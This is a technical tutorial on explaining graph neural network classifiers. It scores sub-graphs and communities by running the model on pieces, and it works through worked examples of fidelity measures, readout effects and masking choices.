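# Explaining graph neural network classifiers by scoring sub-graphs and communities for class evidence

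## Graph classifiers and what it means to explain one afterwards

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, while in a social network they are people and their connections. A graph classifier is a GNN that takes a whole graph and returns a probability for each class. A standard use is to label a molecule as mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations) or not. The classifier outputs only these probabilities, so a chemist who wants to know which atoms led to the label needs a further procedure.

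Some explanation methods run the trained classifier again on pieces of the graph and score each piece by how strongly the output supports a chosen class. A piece can be a single node, a connected sub-graph or a community, which is a group of nodes with more edges among themselves than to the rest of the graph. The meaning of the score depends on how the classifier computes its output.

### From a graph to a probability

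The classifier receives a graph with n nodes as two tables. The adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node, containing what is known about that node. In *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation*, a paper on scoring communities, Calderaro, Lo Bosco and colleagues (2024) described each atom in a molecule with 14 numbers for its chemical properties. The nodes in their artificial graphs had no properties, so they used each node's degree, which is the number of edges connected to it.

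The classifier then updates the node vectors in a series of layers. In each layer every node collects its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own, a step known as message passing. A common version is the graph convolution of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

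Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors after $l$ layers, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is A with an extra edge from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own vector. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the degrees, counting the extra edge. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node v the formula comes to

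$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\,\tilde{d}_v}}\right)$$

where u runs over v and its neighbours, and $\tilde{d}$ is the degree with the self-edge. The division by degrees keeps well-connected nodes from swamping the rest. Kipf and Welling had a numerical reason for this exact form: a simpler version can make values explode or vanish when a deep network applies it many times over.

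A chain of three nodes, 1–2–3, shows the effect. Suppose each node has one feature, equal to 1 at node 1 and 0 at the other two, and the weight is 1. The degrees with self-edges are 2, 3 and 2. After one layer, node 1 holds 1/√4 = 0.5, node 2 holds 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, and node 3 still holds 0. After a second layer, node 3 holds about 0.17, all of which came from node 1. In general, a node's vector after k layers depends on everything within k steps of it (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*). This matters for explanation because each node's final vector includes information from other nodes.

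The readout combines all the node vectors into one vector for the graph. It has to work for any number of nodes in any order, and the usual choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. According to Xu and colleagues, a sum can retain how many nodes of each kind there are, a mean retains only the proportions, and a maximum retains only which kinds occur. Doubling every node therefore changes the sum but not the mean. *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Readouts* (2022) compares these three with several readouts that have trainable parts.

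A final linear layer turns the graph vector into one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits $z_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier that Calderaro and colleagues trained is typical of the field, with three graph convolution layers, a mean readout, one linear layer and a softmax. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 1.7 and −0.5 give the first class a probability of 0.90, and so do logits of 11.7 and 9.5.

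### What a post-hoc explanation is

A *post-hoc* explainer is applied after training. The weights stay fixed, so the explainer can only vary the input or inspect the calculation. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) contrasts post-hoc explainers with self-explanatory models, which produce a prediction and its explanation together. According to the tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0* by Khan, Ke and colleagues, a self-explanatory model may be less accurate, while a post-hoc method leaves accuracy unchanged but may report features that merely correlate with the task.

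The result is usually either a set of nodes (or edges) or a score for every node or piece. A threshold turns scores into a set. Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, define an explanation of one prediction as a compact sub-graph of the input to which the model gives the same label as it gives the whole. The sub-graph has to be compact because otherwise the whole graph would qualify as its own explanation. This definition requires the sub-graph to be sufficient for the label. A user might also want it to be necessary, meaning that the label changes when the sub-graph is removed, but the definition does not require this.

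An explanation of this kind describes the model, and only indirectly the chemistry. If a classifier has learned an accidental regularity in its training data, a correct explanation will point to that regularity. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the survey whose classification most later work follows, requires an explanation to find what is important to the model, regardless of what people think is important.

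Explaining a whole class is a different task from explaining one prediction. Chen and colleagues define a class explanation as a distinctive pattern that is common among the graphs the model assigns to class c, and that the model also assigns to c when it stands alone. XGNN, an early method, trains a generator to build such a pattern from scratch, one edge at a time, and rewards it when the classifier's output for the target class rises. For molecules, the user can add rules, for instance that no atom may exceed its valency. But Yuan and colleagues note that the generated pattern may not exist in any real graph. Explanations of one prediction stay within a real input and are easier to understand, but experts have to examine them graph by graph. Piece-scoring also explains one graph at a time, so a claim about the whole class would require many graphs and some way of matching their pieces.

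### Gradients, masks, surrogates and decomposition

Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as each input feature changes, and treat a large rate as a sign of importance. They take little compute, needing one forward and one backward pass through the network. They work less well when the output saturates, or levels off near its maximum, because the gradient is then close to zero even for features that matter.

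A close relative, class activation mapping, uses the final node vectors in place of gradients. With a mean readout and a linear last layer, the logit of class c is

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_v w_c \cdot h_v$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the last layer's weights and constant for that class. The logit is thus a plain average of one term per node (plus the constant), and the method takes each term as that node's score. It looks like an exact answer, and as arithmetic it is one. But each $h_v$ has already absorbed the vectors around it, so the term describes a neighbourhood, and treating it as the importance of node v is a guess.

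Decomposition methods distribute the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the input nodes, so that the nodes' shares add up to the score. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour near the input and explain that model instead. For example, PGM-Explainer repeatedly disturbs the features of randomly chosen nodes, records how the prediction changes, and fits a Bayesian network (a model of which variables depend on which) to the results.

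Perturbation methods change the input and watch the output. Piece-scoring is one branch of this group and learned masks are another. The best-known mask method is GNNExplainer, from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. Its goal is the small sub-graph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the model is fixed, the first term is constant, and the task is to find the sub-graph that makes the prediction least uncertain. Trying every sub-graph is impractical, because a molecule with 30 bonds has about a billion subsets of bonds. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights, preserving the classifier's prediction while a penalty pushes the total weight down. A second mask does the same for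 node features. The user then drops the edges with low weights. For graph classification, the remaining edges need not be connected, and Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest connected part where the explanation should be a single group, as in chemistry.

Fractional weights are also a problem because no training molecule had them. The classifier's response to a bond with weight 0.4 may reflect how unusual the input is. Yuan and colleagues discuss this as the "introduced evidence" problem.

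PGExplainer, by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, reduces it by sampling weights that lie close to 0 or 1. Its main difference from GNNExplainer, which starts afresh for each graph, is that it trains one small network on many graphs and can then explain a new graph without further training. This network takes the final vectors of an edge's two end nodes and returns the odds of keeping the edge. Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer ranked the important edges up to 24.7% better than the leading earlier method on graph classification. Yuan and colleagues list it among methods for single predictions, while Khan and colleagues list it among global ones. Its output for a given molecule is still a set of bonds in that molecule, which favours the first classification.

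Piece-scoring chooses candidate pieces that are ordinary graphs, so it needs no fractional edges. It runs the model on each piece, or on the graph without that piece, and compares the outputs. This requires a separate run for every candidate, whereas a gradient requires only two passes.

Some evidence suggests that whole sub-graphs are the better unit of explanation. A survey by Yuan and colleagues compared several methods on artificial graphs by removing the 30% of the input that each method marked as important. The predicted probability fell by an average of 0.86 for SubgraphX, a search over connected sub-graphs from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), compared with 0.50 for GNNExplainer and 0.49 for a random choice. The gap is large, but the survey and SubgraphX share a lead author, so the result would be more convincing if a group with no method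 in the comparison reproduced it.

### Test graphs with a known answer

Researchers test explainers on graphs where the right answer is known beforehand, because few people can tell whether a highlighted part of a molecule makes sense. Photographs are easier to check, since most people can tell whether a highlighted patch shows a dog.

The first type is artificial. Each graph is a random graph with a small pattern attached, and the pattern determines the class. Calderaro and colleagues made six such datasets from random graphs of 25 nodes. Half the datasets used the Erdős–Rényi model, which places edges at random, and half used the Barabási–Albert model, which produces a few highly connected hubs. The patterns were a house (a square with a triangular roof), a cycle, a wheel (a cycle whose nodes all connect to a central node) and a grid. In a two-class dataset, 500 graphs contain one pattern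 and 500 contain the other. The pattern's nodes are the ground-truth explanation.

That ground truth describes how the graphs were made, but the model may have learned something narrower. In BA-2Motifs, a widely used dataset, graphs in one class contain a house and graphs in the other contain a five-node cycle. A house is a five-node cycle with one more edge across it. A classifier could in principle separate the classes by that edge, or by the triangle it creates, and an explainer that correctly marked only the triangle would lose points for missing the rest of the house.

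The second type consists of molecules in which chemists know which group of atoms is responsible for the label. In the Benzene dataset, which has 12,000 molecules, the task is to tell whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the correct explanation is the ring's atoms. In two other datasets, the label depends on two groups being present together, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. The correct explanation is less clear for mutagenicity data because the label comes from biology. Ying and colleagues counted carbon rings, NH₂ and NO₂ as the known causes. Calderaro and colleagues used a list of five groups that includes NH₂ and NO₂ but not carbon rings, so an explainer that marks a carbon ring is correct only under the first list.

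These datasets have no ground-truth explanations for negative predictions. A molecule without a benzene ring has no atoms that represent the ring's absence, but every explainer that Calderaro and colleagues tested still returned some nodes.

### A graph with three communities

An invented graph of 15 nodes can illustrate the arithmetic of scoring pieces of a graph. Its nodes form three communities, with five nodes in A, six in B and four in C. Edges are dense inside each community, and a single edge joins each pair of communities, so removing any one community leaves the other two connected. A two-class model gives the graph a probability of 0.90 of being positive and 0.10 of being negative, so the positive logit is about 2.2 higher than the negative one. As with most graphs outside a test set, nobody knows the right explanation in advance.

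Scoring the communities one at a time takes three runs of the model, scoring the nodes one at a time takes 15, and scoring every possible set of nodes would take 32,767. However, information passes between communities. The node in A at the end of the edge to B receives B's vectors during message passing, so part of what A contributes to the 0.90 comes from B.

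## Choosing the class, the question and the measure of success

Running the classifier on community A, B or C returns a probability for every class. The user has to decide which probability to read, what question it should answer and how to judge the finished explanation. Different choices can reverse the result.

### Predicted, correct and rival classes

Suppose the 15-node graph is really negative, so the model's positive prediction, at 0.90, is wrong. Run on community C alone, the model gives 0.7 for negative and 0.3 for positive. If 0.5 counts as neutral, C supports the correct class and opposes the prediction. From the same outputs, a user who scores the communities for the predicted class will rank C low and probably leave it out of the explanation, while a user who scores them for the correct class may rank it first.

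The predicted class is available for every graph and is the natural target for justifying an output, for instance when a company drops a candidate drug because the classifier labelled it mutagenic. GECo, the community method from Calderaro and colleagues, uses this target. In the journal version (Amato, Calderaro and colleagues, 2026, *GECo*), the method stores the probability that the classifier assigns to the whole graph's predicted class when given each community alone. The preprint listed the graph's label among the algorithm's inputs, but no step used it, and the journal version leaves it out.

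For debugging, it is more useful to score the correct class. The score of 0.7 suggests that the model responds to C correctly, so the error probably comes from A, B or how the three combine. Scoring the same communities for the predicted class then shows which ones favour the wrong answer. But the correct class has to be known, so this works only on test data or on cases that have since been labelled. The choice between the two classes matters only when the prediction is wrong.

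A third use is to study the data. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for comparing explainers, distinguishes explaining the model (its predicted labels) from explaining the phenomenon (the true labels). A chemist who wants to learn what makes molecules mutagenic is interested in the phenomenon and uses the model to study it, which is reasonable only if the model is accurate for the right reasons.

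Amara and colleagues also evaluated explainers separately on correct and wrong predictions, using five real datasets. Scores were generally lower on the wrong predictions, where only Saliency, a gradient method, could still explain the model's behaviour. They concluded that studies which mix the two groups are biased towards gradient methods. Their models classified nodes, so the pattern may not hold for models that classify whole graphs, but reporting errors separately takes almost no extra work.

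Naming a rival class can change how pieces of a graph are ranked when there are three classes, but not when there are two, because evidence for one of two classes is evidence against the other. Suppose a model that distinguishes cycles, wheels and grids predicts "cycle". Given piece P alone, the model assigns the three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Given piece Q alone, it assigns 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. P scores higher for "cycle", but Q is a much better explanation of why the model chose "cycle" over "wheel", because it favours "cycle" by 4.5 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 for P.

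A counterfactual explanation can also target a rival class. Chen and colleagues define such an explanation as a graph as close as possible to the original that the model labels differently. In *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) let the user name the class to reach. Their method deletes some edges that support the prediction, then uses a trained network, with the desired class as an extra input, to propose edges to add. Methods that score pieces of a graph can only remove parts, so they can show that deleting one edge turns a house into a five-node cycle, but not that adding an edge turns the cycle into a house.

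### Enough, needed, or an average share

Running the model on a piece alone (an isolated run) tests whether the piece is sufficient for the prediction, and running it on the graph without the piece (a removal run) tests whether the piece is necessary.

Isolated runs and removal runs can disagree completely. If a classifier has learned to detect benzene rings and a molecule has two separate ones, each ring is sufficient but neither is necessary. Removing one ring at a time would therefore reveal nothing, since the other remains. In the fluoride–carbonyl dataset, the label requires both groups, so removing either one changes it. Neither group is enough alone, so running each in isolation would reveal nothing.

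Another option is the Shapley value, which is the average of what a part adds over all the orders in which the parts could be added. It gives each ring half the credit in one molecule and each group half the credit in the other, so it detects the parts in both molecules but cannot distinguish the two situations.

The choice of question depends on what the user will do with the answer. A chemist who wants to redesign a molecule so that it loses its label needs to know which parts are necessary for that label, while someone screening other molecules for warning signs needs a part that is sufficient for it.

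### Three formal definitions

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compares three exact versions of these ideas. Here G is the input graph, R is a part of it and g is the classifier.

The simplest explanation is the smallest sub-graph R of G that keeps the label, so that g(R) = g(G). Azzolin and colleagues call this a trivial explanation and show that, under idealised assumptions, several popular self-explanatory models are trained to produce it.

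A prime-implicant explanation, a notion from logic, has to satisfy a stronger condition. The label must stay the same however much of the rest of the graph one puts back:

$$g(R') = g(G) \quad \text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

and no proper part of R may have this property.

A faithful explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and here each is a matter of degree. Let Δ be 1 if a change to the graph changes the label, and 0 otherwise. Then

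$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}$$

The average in Suf is taken over changes to the rest of the graph with R held fixed, and the average in Nec is taken over changes to R with the rest held fixed. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec, so it is zero whenever Nec is zero. According to the paper, Nec reaches 1 when every change to R alters the label, but the printed formula gives 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, in that case. For the same reason, Suf cannot fall below 1/e, or about 0.37.

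A triangle is enough to distinguish the three definitions. One classifier labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and another does so if no node is isolated. Both label the triangle positive.

| Type of explanation | "Has an edge" | "No isolated node" |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest label-preserving part | any one edge | any one edge |
| Prime implicant | any one edge | any two edges |
| Smallest part with full sufficiency and non-zero necessity | all three edges | any two edges |

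One edge with its two end nodes contains no isolated node, so by itself it keeps the label under both classifiers. But putting back the third node without its edges makes the second classifier switch to negative, because that node is isolated. Two edges reach all three nodes, so nothing added afterwards can change the label.

The bottom row shows the effect of redundancy. The first classifier's label changes only if all three edges are deleted, because deleting one or two still leaves an edge. A single edge therefore has zero necessity and zero faithfulness, although it is a perfect answer under the other two definitions. The top row also shows a weakness of small explanations. Azzolin and colleagues use this pair of rules to prove that two different classifiers can have identical smallest explanations on every graph they label the same way.

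Isolated runs can do worse on negative predictions. Consider a graph of three nodes with an edge between the first two. The second classifier labels it negative because the third node is isolated, so a user would expect the explanation to be that node. But isolated runs give all three nodes the same negative label, because any node is isolated when it stands alone. Removal runs do better here, since the graph becomes positive only when the third node is removed.

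Azzolin and colleagues prove that when a classifier's label depends on the presence of a pattern, the smallest label-preserving part of a positive graph is also a prime implicant. This gives isolated runs a sound basis in a task like detecting benzene rings, provided that the model has learned that rule. It gives them no such basis when the label depends on the graph as a whole. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the task is to predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and neither kind of explanation shows that the model compares the two counts. In a graph with six red and four blue nodes, one red node is enough to keep the label, while a prime implicant consists of four red nodes, enough to match all the blue nodes that could be put back.

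Prime implicants also take a lot of computation to verify. For community A in the 15-node graph, there are 1,024 node sets that contain it, one for each subset of the other ten nodes. If only whole communities can be put back, just four node sets contain A, and checking them is easy. The guarantee is then weaker, since the label might still change when only part of B is put back. The theory concerns self-explanatory models. It is expected to apply to many post-hoc explainers as well, because they also look for the smallest sub-graph that explains the prediction, but this has not been proved.

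### Fid+ and Fid−

The usual measures of necessity and sufficiency are Fid+ and Fid−, where "Fid" is short for fidelity. Fid+ is the change in output when the explanation is removed, and high values are good. Fid− is the change when only the explanation is kept, and low values are good. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the label forms for N graphs are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,G\setminus m} = y_i)\Big)$$

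$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,m} = y_i)\Big)$$

and the probability forms are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i\setminus m_i)_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(m_i)_{y_i}\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is the explanation of graph $G_i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's label for the whole graph, and the superscripts mark the model's labels for the graph without the explanation and for the explanation alone. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $f(\cdot)_{y}$ is the probability of class y. The target $y_i$ is the original prediction, so the first term in the label forms is always 1.

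Suppose a graph has ten nodes, numbered 1 to 10, and an explainer marks nodes 2 to 7. A two-class model scores the whole graph 0.90 for the positive class, the six marked nodes alone 0.75, and the other four alone 0.35.

| Measure | Label form | Probability form |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| Fid− | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |

This is a perfect explanation under the label form. The probability form is more sensitive because it measures how far the output moved, not only whether it crossed 0.5.

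*GInX-Eval* (2023) and Calderaro and colleagues, among others, change the formula by measuring against the true label and taking the absolute value of each difference. GECo's evaluation therefore uses the true class, while its algorithm scores communities for the predicted class. With two classes the mismatch is harmless, because the absolute difference is 1 exactly when the model's prediction changes, whichever class is the target. With three classes it can matter. If the model mistakes a wheel for a cycle, then returns "grid" once the explanation is removed, the difference is 0 for the true label but 1 for the predicted label. Only two of the ten GECo datasets have three classes, so the effect on its results is probably small.

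Taking the absolute value has a larger effect on the probability form. When Yuan and colleagues kept the top 30% of each graph, SubgraphX had a negative Fid− on five of six datasets, including −0.11 on a set of sentence graphs from Twitter. A negative value means that, on average, the model gave the explanation alone a higher probability than the whole graph. This counts as better than perfect under a signed average, but with absolute values the Twitter result would be an error of at least 0.11.

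Both measures test only one change to the graph, deleting everything inside or everything outside the explanation, whereas the formal definitions average over many changes. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) fits the existing measures into one template with two settings: how to measure the change in output and which changes to the graph to allow. It proves that the same explanation can score well under one choice of allowed changes and badly under another. In one experiment, explanations from the model LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and those from GSAT scored 78 under one choice, but LECI's scored 82 and GSAT's 84 under another. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal illustrates the point but is weak evidence about the two models. A fidelity score is hard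 to interpret without its settings. Even with fixed settings, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found cases where removing half the edges of the correct explanation raised Fid+.

### The characterization score

Amara and colleagues combine the two measures into a characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}$$

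The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With equal weights, the ten-node example scores 1 in the label form and 2 × 0.55 × 0.85 / (0.55 + 0.85) ≈ 0.67 in the probability form. A user who cares mainly about necessity could give it a weight of 0.8 and sufficiency 0.2, which lowers the probability-form score to 0.59. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an explainer cannot make up for poor necessity with excellent sufficiency. It assumes that both parts lie between 0 and 1, which may not hold for signed probability forms.

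Average scores don't show how often the same explanation is both sufficient and necessary. Suppose the explanations are sufficient but not necessary for half the test graphs, and necessary but not sufficient for the other half. Fid+, Fid− and the characterization score are then all 0.5, although no explanation has both properties. Reporting the share of graphs whose explanations pass both tests would avoid this problem.

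It also helps to check which measure a paper calls Fid+ and which it calls Fid−. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) prints a formula for Fid+ that keeps the explanation and one for Fid− that removes it, but combines them with the usual characterization formula. Taken literally, these formulas would give a nearly perfect explanation a score close to zero.

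In practice, sufficiency is easier to achieve than necessity. On ten real node-classification datasets, Amara and colleagues found that most of their twelve explainers returned very good sufficient explanations, but only three (Saliency, Occlusion and a simple ranking by distance) had a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings they tried. Redundancy of the two-ring kind may partly explain the difference. The best method depended on the question. Saliency was best at finding necessary explanations, while Occlusion, which removes one edge at a time, was among the better choices for sufficient ones.

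The size of the explanation affects all of these scores. An explanation that contains the whole graph has a Fid− of zero. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out, which is 0.4 for the ten-node mask. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) instead delete edges in order of their scores and count the deletions needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. This method suits explainers that return a ranking rather than a set.

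### Graph explanation accuracy

Where a ground-truth explanation exists, one can compare the marked nodes with it directly. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, define graph explanation accuracy (GEA) through the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union:

$$\mathrm{JAC} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GEA} = \max_{M \in \zeta}\ \mathrm{JAC}(M, M^p)$$

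TP is the number of nodes the explainer marked correctly, FP the number it marked wrongly and FN the number it missed. $M^p$ is the explainer's mask. The set ζ contains every valid ground truth, because a molecule may have several groups that each justify its label. The score uses the ground truth that best matches the mask.

In the ten-node graph, suppose a five-node pattern occupies nodes 1 to 5. The mask of nodes 2 to 7 has four correct nodes, two wrong ones and one missing, so its accuracy is 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Now suppose nodes 6 to 10 form a second copy of the pattern and either copy counts as a right answer. The mask's overlap with the second copy is only 2/9, so its score remains 0.57. An explainer that marked both copies in full would score 5/10 = 0.50, which is lower than the score of the mask with errors. To prevent this, a benchmark can include the two copies together in ζ as another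 right answer.

This accuracy measures agreement with the data, but the model may have learned something else, such as the triangle in a house. Amato and colleagues value ground truth because it can reveal this mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark around ground truth, but they consider it the wrong standard for explaining a model that has learned something else. Nerini and colleagues go further and use only measures that need no ground truth.

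Their position seems right for claims about the model. Low accuracy can come from a poor explainer or from a model that relies on something unexpected. We cannot tell which from accuracy alone, but fidelity can help. If an explanation misses the planted pattern but has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−, the model has probably learned something else, and the explainer may have found it.

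## Running the trained model on part of a graph

Fid+, Fid− and every method that scores pieces of a graph depend on the classifier's output for part of the graph. The classifier has no setting for ignoring some nodes, so the user has to build an input in which the rest of the graph is missing or carries no information. There are several ways to do this, and they give different outputs.

### Cutting, masking and down-weighting

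The most direct way to run the model on part of a graph is to cut out the induced sub-graph, which consists of the part's nodes and every edge that joins two of them. This means deleting all other nodes from the adjacency and feature matrices. Amato and colleagues run the model on each community this way. To run the model with a pattern removed, *GRAPHSHAP* (2022), a method that scores small recurring patterns, deletes only the pattern's edges and keeps its nodes, which still count in the readout.

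Masking leaves every edge in place and overwrites the features of the unwanted nodes. SubgraphX overwrites them with zeros instead of removing the nodes because graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure, according to *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphSHAP-IQ, a method for dividing credit among nodes. GraphSHAP-IQ masks with the average of each feature over the graph. It also avoids cutting because, according to the paper, GNNs adapt to particular structures, such as those of molecules, and perform poorly on isolated sub-graphs.

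The third option is to give unwanted edges a weight below 1, as GNNExplainer does while it searches for a mask.

The chain 1–2–3 shows how much the choice matters. Suppose every node has a single feature equal to 1, and the network has one graph convolution layer with a trained weight of 1. The user wants the output without node 3.

| Treatment of node 3 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
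| None (whole graph) | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 2.97 |
| Cut out | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Edge deleted, node kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Feature set to zero | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| Feature set to the average | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 2.97 |
| Edge weight 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.98 |

Setting the feature to the average changes nothing here, because every node already has the average value. The same would happen in the BA-2Motifs graphs used to test SubgraphX, where all nodes have identical features. Every piece would get the same output as the whole graph.

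Masking removes a node's features but leaves the node in the graph, so node 3 still receives a message from node 2 and contributes 0.41 to the readout. If the class depends on how nodes are linked, as with houses and cycles, the masked nodes are still part of the pattern. Masking is therefore better for studying what the nodes are, and cutting is better for studying structure.

Zeros are also not always neutral. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature propagation in Learning on Graphs* (2021), a study of graphs with missing features, found that zeros mainly shrink the averaged vectors in a graph convolution, while random values corrupt them. It suggests that a GNN can learn to ignore zeros fairly easily, but training only on complete graphs does not reward this.

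Fractional edge weights can change the label a classifier predicts. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) took a BA-2Motifs graph that their classifier labelled correctly and gave the edges of the pattern a weight of 0.9 and the other edges 0.3. The classifier mislabelled the weighted graph. Mask methods produce weights like these when they are close to the correct explanation.

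### What a cut changes inside the network

Cutting a community out of a graph removes the messages that crossed the cut. In a graph convolution, it also changes the weights of the remaining messages, because the layer divides by node degrees. Suppose a node in community A has three neighbours in A and one in B. Counting the self-edge, its degree is 5 in the full graph and 4 when A stands alone. The weight on the node's own vector therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/4, and the weight on a message from a neighbour of degree 4 rises from 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 to 0.25.

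With three layers, the lost messages affect nodes up to three steps from the deleted part, and the changed degrees affect nodes one step further away. In a small, dense community, deletion therefore affects every node. Masking keeps the degrees fixed, so it only affects nodes up to three steps away.

Amato and colleagues used node degree as a feature in their artificial graphs, and cutting out a sub-graph can make that feature out of date. Suppose a corner of a house has two edges inside the house and one that attaches it to the random graph. After the cut, the user can keep its feature at 3 or recompute it as 2. The old value counts an edge that no longer exists, whereas in training the feature always matched the number of edges. Recomputing restores the match but changes the features of the piece under test. The difference is largest for a hub, which might go from 12 edges to 2. Code that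 only selects rows of the feature matrix keeps the old values. Recomputing seems the better default, since it produces a graph that could at least have occurred in training.

Most implementations add trainable constants, called bias terms, to each layer, although the formula from Kipf and Welling omits them. Bias terms allow a classifier to predict a class without any evidence for it. In *DT+GNN* (2022), a GNN built out of decision trees was trained to distinguish houses from cycles, but it learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". If a user ran such a model on three random background nodes, it would predict "cycle", and the nodes would look like strong evidence for a cycle. Khan and colleagues list bias terms among the current problems in explaining GNNs.

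### The readout can matter more than the piece

Suppose a graph has 5 motif nodes that each contribute +6 to the score for a class and 25 background nodes that each contribute −1. For simplicity, assume that cutting does not change these contributions.

| Input | Mean readout | Sum readout |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 5/30 ≈ 0.17 | 5 |
| Motif alone | 30/5 = 6 | 30 |
| Background alone | −1 | −25 |
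| One motif node alone | 6 | 6 |

If the score is the difference between two logits, the mean readout gives the whole graph a probability of 0.54 and the motif alone 0.998. The motif is unchanged, but its nodes are no longer averaged with 25 others. This dilution can make Fid− negative, here 0.54 − 0.998 ≈ −0.46. With a sum readout, both probabilities are above 0.99, so removing the other nodes barely changes the probability.

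The last row shows a problem if the explanation should contain the complete motif. Under a mean readout, one motif node scores as high as all five, so the isolated runs give no reason to prefer the complete motif to a fragment. In a real network the fragment would usually score lower, because its nodes would not receive messages from the rest of the motif. Under a sum readout, larger pieces tend to get more extreme scores, so a big community with weak evidence per node can outrank a small one with strong evidence.

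Masked nodes still count in the average under a mean readout. If the 25 masked nodes contributed exactly zero, the motif would score 30/30 = 1, compared with 6 after cutting. Scores from the two procedures are not on the same scale, so a report should state the readout and how the unwanted nodes were handled.

### What counts as no evidence

Interpreting the model's output for a piece of a graph requires knowing the reference output, which is what the model returns when there is no evidence. If the output for the positive class is 0.30, the piece supports that class when the reference output is 0.20 and opposes it when the reference output is 0.50.

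A mean readout is undefined on an empty graph because it divides zero by zero. A sum readout is well defined and gives a vector of zeros, so only the constants in the last layer contribute to the output, but classifiers are not trained on graphs without nodes.

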